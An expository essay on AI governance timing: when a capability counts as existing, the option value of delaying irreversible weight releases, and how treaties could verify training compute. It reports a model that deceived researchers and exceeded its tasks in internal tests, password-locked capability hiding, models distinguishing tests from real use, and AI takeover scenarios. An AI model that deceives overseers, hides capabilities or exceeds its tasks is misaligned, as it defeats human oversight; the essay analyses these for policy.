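# Which AI governance interventions lose their value once a capability exists

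## What it means for an AI capability to exist

AI governance measures are the rules, institutions, promises and technical safeguards that governments and companies use to try to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Some measures work whenever they come into force. A law against fraud, for example, covers new software as well as old. Others work only if they are in force before a particular event, such as the end of a model's training or its release online for anyone to download. A rule on who may train a dangerous model achieves little once somebody has trained it and thousands of people have copies.

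Whether a measure comes too late depends on whether the capability it concerns already exists. A capability exists if a trained model can do the task when someone prompts and equips it competently, whether or not anyone has noticed. It may exist inside one company for months before the product launch, which people often treat as the day it arrived.

### How developers make and run a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised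 chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). For GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run up to then, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is unrefined. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour and skills, for example by training it further on examples from one field or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. Post-training takes less computation than pre-training but a great deal of human labour, and a growing share of recent progress has come from it.

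During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, each of which is a working but unfinished model. The finished model is also a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

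Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett gives figures of 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training a frontier model and a single cluster of only a few GPUs for running it. Training passes an enormous number of examples through the network and corrects the weights after each batch, and developers spread this work across thousands of chips to finish within months. Answering a question only requires passing one piece of text through weights that no longer change. A company with millions of customers still needs a great many chips because it repeats this small job so often, but someone who wants the model for a single purpose needs only a few. Barnett adds that this gap depends on how AI is currently built and may narrow, because newer models often compute for longer before they answer, which makes each use more expensive.

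### The usual order of events

Between the purchase of the chips and the moment when a capability is commonplace, eight events usually follow one another.

| Event | What has changed |
|---|---|
| The developer acquires the chips | A large training run is possible, but there is no model yet |
| The run begins | The developer is spending weeks or months of computation on a model whose skills nobody can fully predict |
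| The weights acquire the capability | Some checkpoint can do the task, if someone asks it well |
| Someone notices | The developer can take the capability into account in its decisions |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff use the model in their work |
| Public deployment | Customers use the model through the developer's servers |
| Outsiders copy the weights | People whom the developer does not control can run and alter the model |
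| Others catch up | A substitute, meaning another model, gives its users much the same capability |

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, went through the middle of this sequence in early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, says that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. Internal use began on 24 February. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that would offer the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, and reported that it had already used the model to find thousands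 of such flaws. Anthropic's employees therefore had access to a capability that would alarm governments for at least six weeks while the public did not.

Not every model follows this order or pace. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, as Field, Douglas and Krueger note in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may use a model only internally for its whole lifetime. If a developer publishes a model's weights, others can copy the model almost as soon as it is publicly deployed, and a thief could copy it before any customer has access. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities may go undetected until after deployment, partly because models have become better at telling a test from real use.

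Internal deployment is easy to overlook because it isn't publicly visible. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as "upstream" of public deployment, since a company that uses its best model for AI research is already shaping the next one.

### Four things that "exists" can mean

Two people can disagree about whether a capability exists and both be right, because "exists" has at least four meanings. As the table shows, these meanings differ in who can use the capability.

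A capability can be latent in a model's weights before anyone has prompted the model in the right way to reveal it. Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software seems to have begun like this. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. The Chinese company Z.ai offers a more ambiguous example. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, a model from August 2026, Z.ai calls the model's hacking skill "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. Yet Z.ai had deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company may have been surprised by how quickly the skill developed, but it can hardly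 have been surprised that the model improved at hacking.

Once a developer has run the right tests, it knows that the capability exists, and the capability can stay at this stage indefinitely. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks done without human assistance, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. A developer can also know about a capability without using it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026)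 distinguishes models that are merely unreleased from models that do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining its core systems.

Many people would say that a capability exists only when customers can use it, although it can remain in the model's weights after they lose access. Customers send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, but they never hold the weights. The developer may limit access to a few customers, as happened with Mythos Preview and, in its first days, GPT-6 Astra. It can also withdraw access. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had to pull two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, in June 2026 over fears that they would help hackers.

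Publishing a model's weights makes its capabilities available to anyone with suitable hardware. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and held the weights back for two weeks of safety testing. It then released them under a permissive licence (DeepLearning.AI, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The download page has since shown 410,074 downloads in one month. Z.ai acknowledged in advance that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication, so it cannot do with GLM-5.3 what Anthropic did with Fable 5.

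### A skill nobody has found, and a model that may be gone

The definition counts a model's dangerous skill as an existing capability even if nobody has managed to draw it out, and there is experimental support for that choice. Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The skills seemed absent to a tester without the password. Yet further training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore them fully, and it could also release skills locked behind other passwords. A few examples would not normally teach a model a difficult skill from nothing, so it makes sense to regard the skill as present all along. Finding out what a model can really do is called elicitation, and it becomes less reliable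 when no human can do the task well enough to demonstrate it, as is the case with the most advanced skills.

Further training can reveal a skill that a model already had, but it can also create one. GLM-5.3 shares its base model with an earlier release, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says every gain came from post-training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning real software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, a similar test with 869 tasks, successes within six hours rose from 39 to 130. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to the US government's centre for assessing AI models (CAISI, 2026). The higher scores alone don't show whether the stronger skill already existed in those weights, which anyone could download, or whether later training created it.

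The skill probably did not yet exist in GLM-5.2, because Z.ai still had a substantial amount of training to do. But people who had downloaded GLM-5.2 were much closer to the skill than people who had nothing. They lacked Z.ai's training method and the computing power to apply it. A workable test is how much remains to be done. If a competent person with the model file could bring the skill out with a few demonstrations, the capability exists. If it takes a new campaign of training, the capability does not exist yet, though it may be near. Some cases fall between these two, and the cheaper post-training becomes, the less reassuring it is that a capability does not exist yet.

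If a developer discovers a dangerous skill in a model and then deletes the model, the capability no longer exists, provided that every copy is gone and no other model has the skill. Outsiders have little means of checking a developer's claim to have done this, because ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and leaves many checkpoints behind. Barnett regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. Even after deletion, the chips, data and code remain, and the staff could use what they remember to repeat the run, perhaps more quickly than the first time.

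For a customer, the announcement is good evidence that the model will not be on sale. It does not prove that the capability is gone, so a rival government would do better to plan as if the developer still knew of the capability and could decide to use it at any time.

### Deadlines, and what becomes of a measure afterwards

A measure's deadline is the last event before which it must be in force to work. Because the deadline is an event rather than a date, it can come sooner than anyone planned. The deadline for Z.ai's partner-only access was unusually clear, because the company could choose who used GLM-5.3 only until it published the weights.

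The deadline also depends on the measure's purpose. A measure meant to prevent anyone from having a certain skill must be in force before any model's weights contain it. A measure meant to keep the skill from criminals while software makers fix their products may still be in time after the developer and a few partners have started using the model, as long as no one steals or releases the weights.

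We can see how an event affects a measure by comparing two worlds on the same day that differ only in whether the event has happened. Let V₀ be the harm the measure would prevent from that day on if the event has not happened, and V₁ the harm it would prevent if the event has happened. Comparing V₀ and V₁ gives four possible outcomes.

- The measure expires if V₁ is close to zero. A ban on training a particular model expires when the training is complete, and a government that still wants to contain the model must turn to monitoring its use, which Barnett considers substantially harder.
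- It weakens if V₁ is smaller than V₀ but still worth having. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models, and this protects less as downloadable models catch up: Epoch AI, a research group, in *Open-weight models*, put their lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026.
- It holds if V₁ and V₀ are about equal. A developer's power to switch off a model on its own servers is as useful after the public launch as before it.
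- It gains value if V₁ is larger than V₀. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each, so getting fixes to users quickly matters more than it did before such models existed.

A governance measure can still work after one event and stop working after a later one. For example, a developer that hosts its model can still switch it off after deploying it publicly, but loses that control once someone else has the weights.

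## Why an irreversible step changes the value of waiting

A government that acts early on a new technology knows little about the danger and may hold back something harmless. Waiting lets it learn more, but in the meantime someone may take a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that while a technology is young, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that by the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

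The dilemma's information premise is that nobody can foresee a new technology's harms well enough to know what to control. Its power premise is that once the harms are plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology and will resist changing it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. The dilemma does not apply to a technology if either premise is false for it.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson compared both premises with about forty years of experience in managing environmental and safety risks. The information premise often turned out to be false. A new kind of engine or factory still burns known fuels and gives off known pollutants, so regulators can predict much of the damage in advance. Most of the big environmental successes involved such predictable damage. The premise was more often true when a technology caused harm in a way scientists had not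 known about. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in wide use when Molina and Rowland found in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. The premise was also more often true of versatile technologies, whose harms depend on what people choose to do with them. Parson counts AI among the hardest cases because the name covers so many activities that a rule aimed at "AI" can easily miss the dangerous ones.

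The outlook is less bleak for particular AI capabilities. Breaking into computers, for example, is an old harm that experts understand well, and Anthropic had information about how good Mythos Preview was at it before the public did.

The power premise has exceptions too. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road but later made manufacturers clean them up. Parson finds that campaigners for controls tend to lose at first, then gain ground as the harm grows and engineers show that the remedy is affordable. Nuclear power was Collingridge's prime example of an uncontrollable technology, yet Parson judges its safety record a success. There are few reactors, competent organisations run them, and hardly anybody opposes strict safety rules in principle. Collingridge had listed large units and heavy capital costs among the things that make a technology hard to correct. Both men can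 be right, because a country may find its reactors quite easy to inspect even if it would struggle to give them up.

Parson adds that catching up late succeeds only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. His example is gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. Once thousands of people have them, society can hardly supervise their use, so it must either step in earlier, during research, or hope for the best. A model on its developer's servers is more like a reactor, while one that anyone can download is more like the kits, and Collingridge's phrase "costly and slow" understates how hard it is to control a technology of the second kind.

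Collingridge's own remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to correct. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling object that he never explains who should have a say in such decisions or how they would get it. Collingridge also leaves open how much a society should give up to keep a decision correctable, a question economists had begun to answer a few years earlier.

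### What the chance to wait is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied irreversible decisions such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who builds now can never make the land wild again, but one who waits can still choose either option next year, when people may know more about what the land is worth in its natural state. The usual method at the time was to replace the uncertain future value with its average and compare the totals, which leaves out the benefit of learning more before choosing.

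The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. An example with invented numbers, in arbitrary units, illustrates what the decision depends on. Suppose releasing the model now is worth 10 to society, and releasing it a year from now is worth 8, because users lose a year's benefit. Never releasing it is worth 0. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it also causes harm of 100.

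| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 5 |
| Wait, learn whether the model is dangerous, then decide | 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 0 | 7.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 8 − 0.05 × 100 | 3 |
| Release now, with recall possible | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 | 8.5 |

Waiting has an expected value 2.6 higher than releasing now, even though the delay reduces the payoff by 2 whenever the model turns out to be safe. The gain comes from the one case in twenty in which the developer learns that the model is dangerous and withholds it. Releasing now would still pass a conventional analysis, because its expected value is positive.

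If the developer learns nothing during the year, it will release the model anyway, with the same risk and less benefit. Delay is also a mistake if the developer can recall the model. If recall limits the net loss in the bad case to 20, as in the last row, releasing at once and watching for trouble is worth 8.5, more than waiting. A measure that delays a release is therefore worthwhile only if the release is irreversible and the developer learns something during the delay.

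By contrast, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can be enough to justify a permanent ban. If the chance of danger were 20 per cent, releasing now would be worth −10, so never releasing would be better even if nobody could learn anything more.

Irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, but the decision-maker still has to weigh that benefit against the costs, so acting now can still be right. In the example, waiting is better only if the chance of danger exceeds about 2.2 per cent, or about 9 per cent if recall is possible. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a critic on this point, quoting Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper to show that they had never treated an irreversible action as forbidden.

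Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business decisions in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm is considering building a factory that it could not resell for what it cost, and next year it will know whether the price of its product has gone up or down. If it builds today, it gives up the chance to decide after seeing the price. Dixit and Pindyck count the value of that lost chance as part of the cost of the factory, so a project that would only break even without it isn't worth building today.

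Economists have disagreed about whether the two approaches measure the same thing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they are formally equivalent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a later proof by Traeger that they are distinct but related. The release example shows how they can differ. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning, which gives 7.6 − 3 = 4.6. Dixit and Pindyck's option value compares the best plan that can use new information with the best plan fixed today, which gives 7.6 − 5 = 2.6. The OECD's chapter uses the name quasi-option value for this smaller figure. The difference of 2 is the value lost by delaying. A government deciding whether to impose a delay should use the 2.6, because spending more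 than that on enforcement would make the delay a net loss.

### What waiting has to teach

The example assumes that a year of waiting is certain to reveal the truth. If the year might instead teach the developer nothing, waiting beats immediate release only when the chance of learning the truth is above about 43 per cent. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how good the tests are, and it is weaker if a model can distinguish a test from real use or if nobody knows how to bring out its most advanced skills.

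The value of waiting also depends on how the information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where research can provide the information without developing the land, from dependent learning, where only development can provide it. Biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the forest, but an oil company has to drill to learn whether there is oil. If learning requires development, that is a reason to develop some of the land now. How much depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

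Both kinds of learning occur with AI models. A developer can test hacking skill in a closed environment before anyone else has the model. But it may have to give some strangers access to find out how large numbers of them would use it. Hosting the model for a limited group of customers is like drilling an exploratory well, because the developer learns from real use and can still withdraw access. The developer would learn more about real use by publishing the weights, but it could no longer act on what it learned.

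Biologists paused work on recombining DNA in the 1970s because some of them feared that the new techniques might create a dangerous organism. They assessed the risks and resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and the feared catastrophe did not happen. Parson tentatively counts this as good risk management, but admits that the scientists may have known so little that their assessment was closer to a ritual and they were simply lucky. The good outcome is consistent with both explanations.

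Measurements of option value are scarce and point in different directions. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, which the OECD describes, Bulte and colleagues found that the value of waiting justified saving more forest. But it mattered much less than correctly estimating the forest's ordinary values, such as its worth to people in other countries. The value of waiting was far more important in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The price respondents put on losing a year in which to learn more was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for cleaner water. Any such measurement for AI would be only as good as the guesses about harm and benefit behind it, and those guesses vary enormously.

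### Points of no return

In the worked example everyone knows which step is irreversible, but in practice the chance to prevent a harm may disappear well before the harm occurs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, makes this argument about AI systems taking control of the world in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which could be years before any AI system holds power.

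Kokotajlo gives three examples. In one, a company has a superhuman system safely contained but does not know how to make it pursue the right goals, and rivals who cannot be persuaded of the danger are about to build their own. In another, much weaker systems earn so much money throughout the economy that political opposition to slowing down has become overwhelming. This is the entrenchment Collingridge described. In the third, AI-driven persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that governments will no longer take a warning seriously, though AI can do little else of note. He adds that influence might be lost gradually over several years instead of on one day, and that this may have already begun.

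Barnett advises governments to act early and conservatively instead of waiting for clearer signals, because they may recognise such a threshold only after crossing it. We do not know how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. Nor do we know, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Of the fifteen developments that he thinks could leave governments unable to restrain AI, he rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

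The example also shows how much a government should pay for such insurance. Suppose nobody can make the developer wait, but the government could set up a way to recall the model. Release would then be worth 8.5 instead of 5, so the power of recall is worth up to 3.5. If there is an even chance that a clear warning will come too late to set it up, waiting for the warning loses 1.75 on average. That is a good reason to pay 0.5 for the power now, but not to pay 4, which is more than the power could be worth even if the threshold is a week away.

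So the argument from hidden thresholds depends on how burdensome the measures are, and Barnett says that his would impose a relatively small burden today. That is probably true of asking developers to report their models' capabilities. He also suggests restricting small buyers from purchasing AI chips directly, which is more intrusive, although he would have them rent computing power over the internet instead. Invisible thresholds also make it hard to know when to relax. A government that isn't reassured by the absence of a warning will reach the same conclusion every year, whether the danger is close or decades off. Barnett avoids the worst of this problem by recommending preparations for a halt rather than a halt itself.

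### Early rules can also be hard to undo

The economics of waiting applies to legislators as much as to developers. If a law is easy to pass and hard to repeal, a legislature that passes it before understanding the problem has also taken an irreversible step.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI observe in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that regulatory systems tend to be "stickier" than people expect. One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law meant to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. Another is SB 1047, a 2024 California AI bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Had SB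 1047 become law, California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

Europe may have a similar problem. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the time left to shape AI is shrinking, but also says the EU's AI Act may be premature. The Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend, so it may commit institutions to rules that don't fit how AI develops.

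Deregulation can also be hard to reverse. A 2025 US budget bill contained a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the clause because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws with federal ones.

Early rules do more serious harm when they keep people from a benefit that would have saved their lives, because lifting the rules later does not help those who have already died. Winter and Bullock mention the argument that overregulation of nuclear power kept countries burning coal, and think it likely that hundreds of thousands of people died early from the resulting air pollution. Parson gives an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone, and a United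 Nations estimate that the Chernobyl accident will eventually have killed about 4,000.

But the nuclear case is awkward for both sides. Parson attributes the industry's good record to the precautions built into its equipment, training and routines, but allows that there may be too many. Some of the rules that made nuclear power expensive may also be why so few people died. The death figures alone cannot show how many rules a government could have safely dropped.

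In the worked example, waiting is the better choice if the benefits forgone during a year's delay reduce the value of release from 10 to 8. If they reduce it to less than about 5.3, because the model would have been most useful this year, waiting is no longer worthwhile, even though the developer learns everything it needs to know.

### Preparing to regulate without restricting development

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on becoming able to regulate well later. They call this "radical optionality", and the scale of the spending is what makes it radical. Governments would require developers to report on their most advanced models, protect employees who reveal dangers, test models, hire experts and help companies guard their weights against theft. Since AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, Winter and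 Bullock would accept a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money on a given measure in return for a 5 per cent chance that it helped.

The case for starting early is that governments need years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure ways to test models and share information. A government that begins only when the danger is unmistakable will be too late for a measured response. It may well do something clumsy and harsh, whereas officials who understand the technology can choose a narrower rule.

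Winter and Bullock believe these preparations would place a negligible burden on companies. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the US government proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and those companies did not object to the basic idea. They concede that independent audits would be more of a burden.

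Critics may reply that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. They have in mind the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers intended for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But a government might need those same powers in a real emergency, and Winter and Bullock say this problem has no solution.

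The worked example also shows that preparation helps only if someone can still act on what it reveals. A well-staffed agency may discover that a model is dangerous, but it can't prevent the release if the developer published the weights the day before. Of the measures on Winter and Bullock's list, weight security does the most to preserve the ability to act, because a developer whose weights are secure can postpone the launch of a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock would begin with voluntary security standards and encourage adoption by making them a condition of government grants and contracts, but those standards would not stop a company that wanted to publish its weights.

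Winter and Bullock accept that real restrictions may become necessary if severe dangers appear, and they expect that a well-informed government could tell when that point has come. Barnett doubts that anyone could, and thinks it may already be too late for restraint once a sufficiently dangerous model exists, because nobody can verify that it has been deleted. The two sides agree on much of what governments should do this year, including reporting, testing and protection for whistleblowers, but disagree on whether a warning will come early enough to be useful.

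### Where the precautionary principle gives no guidance

Bullock (2026) contrasts radical optionality with two better-known approaches, "permissionless innovation" and the precautionary principle. Under permissionless innovation, the state only enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. The strictest version of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might endanger the public until whoever wants to take it has proved it safe. Under the milder version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's version requires regulators to consider the costs of regulating as well as the costs of doing nothing.

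All of these help when only one choice could do irreversible harm. If publishing a model might cause a disaster and holding it back for a year would only inconvenience its users, even the mild version supports a delay. They help much less when both choices could do permanent harm. The OECD's chapter gives climate change as an example. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the warming that occurs while governments wait for better science is also irreversible. Similarly, an AI model that helps criminals might also help stop a pandemic, in which case delaying it for a year could cause deaths too.

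Even if the principle is restricted to irreversible harms, it is unclear which harms count. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs in only one direction. A stricter definition, such as harm that nobody can undo at an acceptable cost, excludes a delayed product launch but includes a death that the product would have prevented.

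Some writers defend the principle for extreme cases by treating human extinction as an infinite loss, so that any chance of it, however small, would outweigh any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. If releasing a model and withholding it both carry some chance of an infinite loss, both have an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation cannot rank them.

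When both choices risk an irreversible loss, finite estimates of those risks can show which is better. The developer who can wait a year and learn the truth might also face a small chance that the delay itself leads to an irreversible loss of 100 that immediate release would have prevented. Waiting is then better only if that chance is below 2.6 per cent. The precautionary principle counts against both choices. Deciding between them requires estimates of how likely each disaster is, and those estimates must be accurate enough to tell 2 per cent from 3.

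## Controls that must be in force before training begins

The developer in the worked example had a finished model and only had to decide whether to release it. Controls on training apply earlier, before any model has the capability. They can cap the size of a training run, or require developers to get permission for a run or report it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data must also happen before the run, but it affects what one model learns and does not limit who may train.

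No government has a full system of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one detailed design as a draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that an AI far better than people at every mental task could wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building one. Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, argues in his own analysis based on it that governments would need nearly the same system just to slow AI development or to make developers use particular safety methods. The design is therefore relevant even to people who don't want a halt.

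### How a control on training would work

The basic rule is a limit on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the simple arithmetic steps that make up training. Scher and colleagues would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allow smaller runs without permission. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when they wrote, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of older models, because 50 to 100 of them had already passed the main limit by mid-2025 and many of their weights were public.

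A developer seeking permission would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation before starting. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present at the site and approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only methods from an approved list.

These controls only work if governments know where the chips are, so each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

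The figure of 16 comes from calculating how long a cluster would take to reach the two compute thresholds. Running efficiently, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster that size could easily reach the lower threshold, but would have to wait a long time to reach the upper one.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. A site with 100,000 chips is conspicuous because of its size and power consumption, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. New chips are easier to follow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them, so inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a registered site.

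Barnett would also require new chips to prove where they are to keep working. A trusted server could send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance. Barnett wants the check to run permanently, because an owner who switched it off could move the chip unnoticed. Scher and colleagues estimate that chip features able to withstand a capable state are two to five years away, so inspectors would at first have to visit in person.

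Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must determine whether the chips are training models or running existing ones. Training requires much faster connections because the chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could require slow cables, which would let the chips run existing models but not train large new ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a less drastic method that resembles auditing a company's accounts. The data centre declares all its large jobs, and inspectors repeat parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust to check that the results match. Power meters give a rough estimate of the data centre's total computation. If the declared jobs account for much less than that total, the data centre has also been running undeclared work.

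### What rival states could check

A government that wants to cheat can lie about a computing job, declare a forbidden job and hope that nobody notices, run a secret job in a known data centre, or build a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues point out that it will choose whichever option is least likely to be discovered, so the system is only as good as its weakest check. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that the system can still work if one fails.

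| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip runs only approved software and keeps a record of its work | Current versions are probably hackable |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Inspectors compare the traffic with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | The declared jobs do not add up to the total | Technical problems remain unsolved |
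| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a secret project | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Their accounts conflict | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the project | Other countries may not believe the evidence |

Inspectors also have to examine models without stealing them. Baker and colleagues suggest using a chip feature called confidential computing. The two sides agree on a testing program and supply their data encrypted, and the hardware releases only the result, which can be as little as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

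The last three layers could provide some assurance almost immediately. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until engineers have made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) broadly agrees. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware, but that others would require major investment in new equipment.

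These findings apply best to very large projects. Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they warn that checking smaller projects would require more intrusive and precise methods. Enforcing the draft treaty would require finding clusters of 17 chips. A state might well be able to prove that it has no secret project the size of today's largest without being able to rule out a small cluster hidden in a warehouse.

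### Why control is cheaper before the run

The case for acting before training rests on three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.
2. The training process makes many copies of the weights.
3. Nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone.
4. It is therefore far cheaper to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain the model afterwards.

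The largest cluster that the treaty leaves unregistered is sixteen H100s. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the weights of the top downloadable models, which take up around 1,000 gigabytes. Inspectors who have to watch a limited number of huge sites before a training run may therefore have to watch every owner of half a million dollars' worth of chips after it.

The first premise is strongest for misuse by small groups and weaker for automated research. Someone who wants advice on making one weapon needs to run the model only a little, but a company that wants a model to do the work of thousands of researchers must run many copies at once, which takes a large data centre that inspectors could find. Baker and colleagues say it isn't clear that a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

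The second premise holds because developers spread a training run over many chips and save checkpoints. Tamper-proof records of every copy would help with the third premise, but Barnett notes that someone might still reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off. The developer, whose word is in doubt, could do this much more easily than an outsider. Surveillance that begins only when someone discovers the danger cannot show that no copy was removed earlier.

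Keeping the model unreleased does not solve this, because someone could still steal it or release it by accident, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out.

The third premise matters most between rivals. A government dealing with a company on its own territory can search its facilities, question employees under oath and punish lies, so it may reasonably accept less than proof. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept considerably lower assurance. The argument strongly supports early action for a treaty between the United States and China, but offers less support for early action when the control is an ordinary national law.

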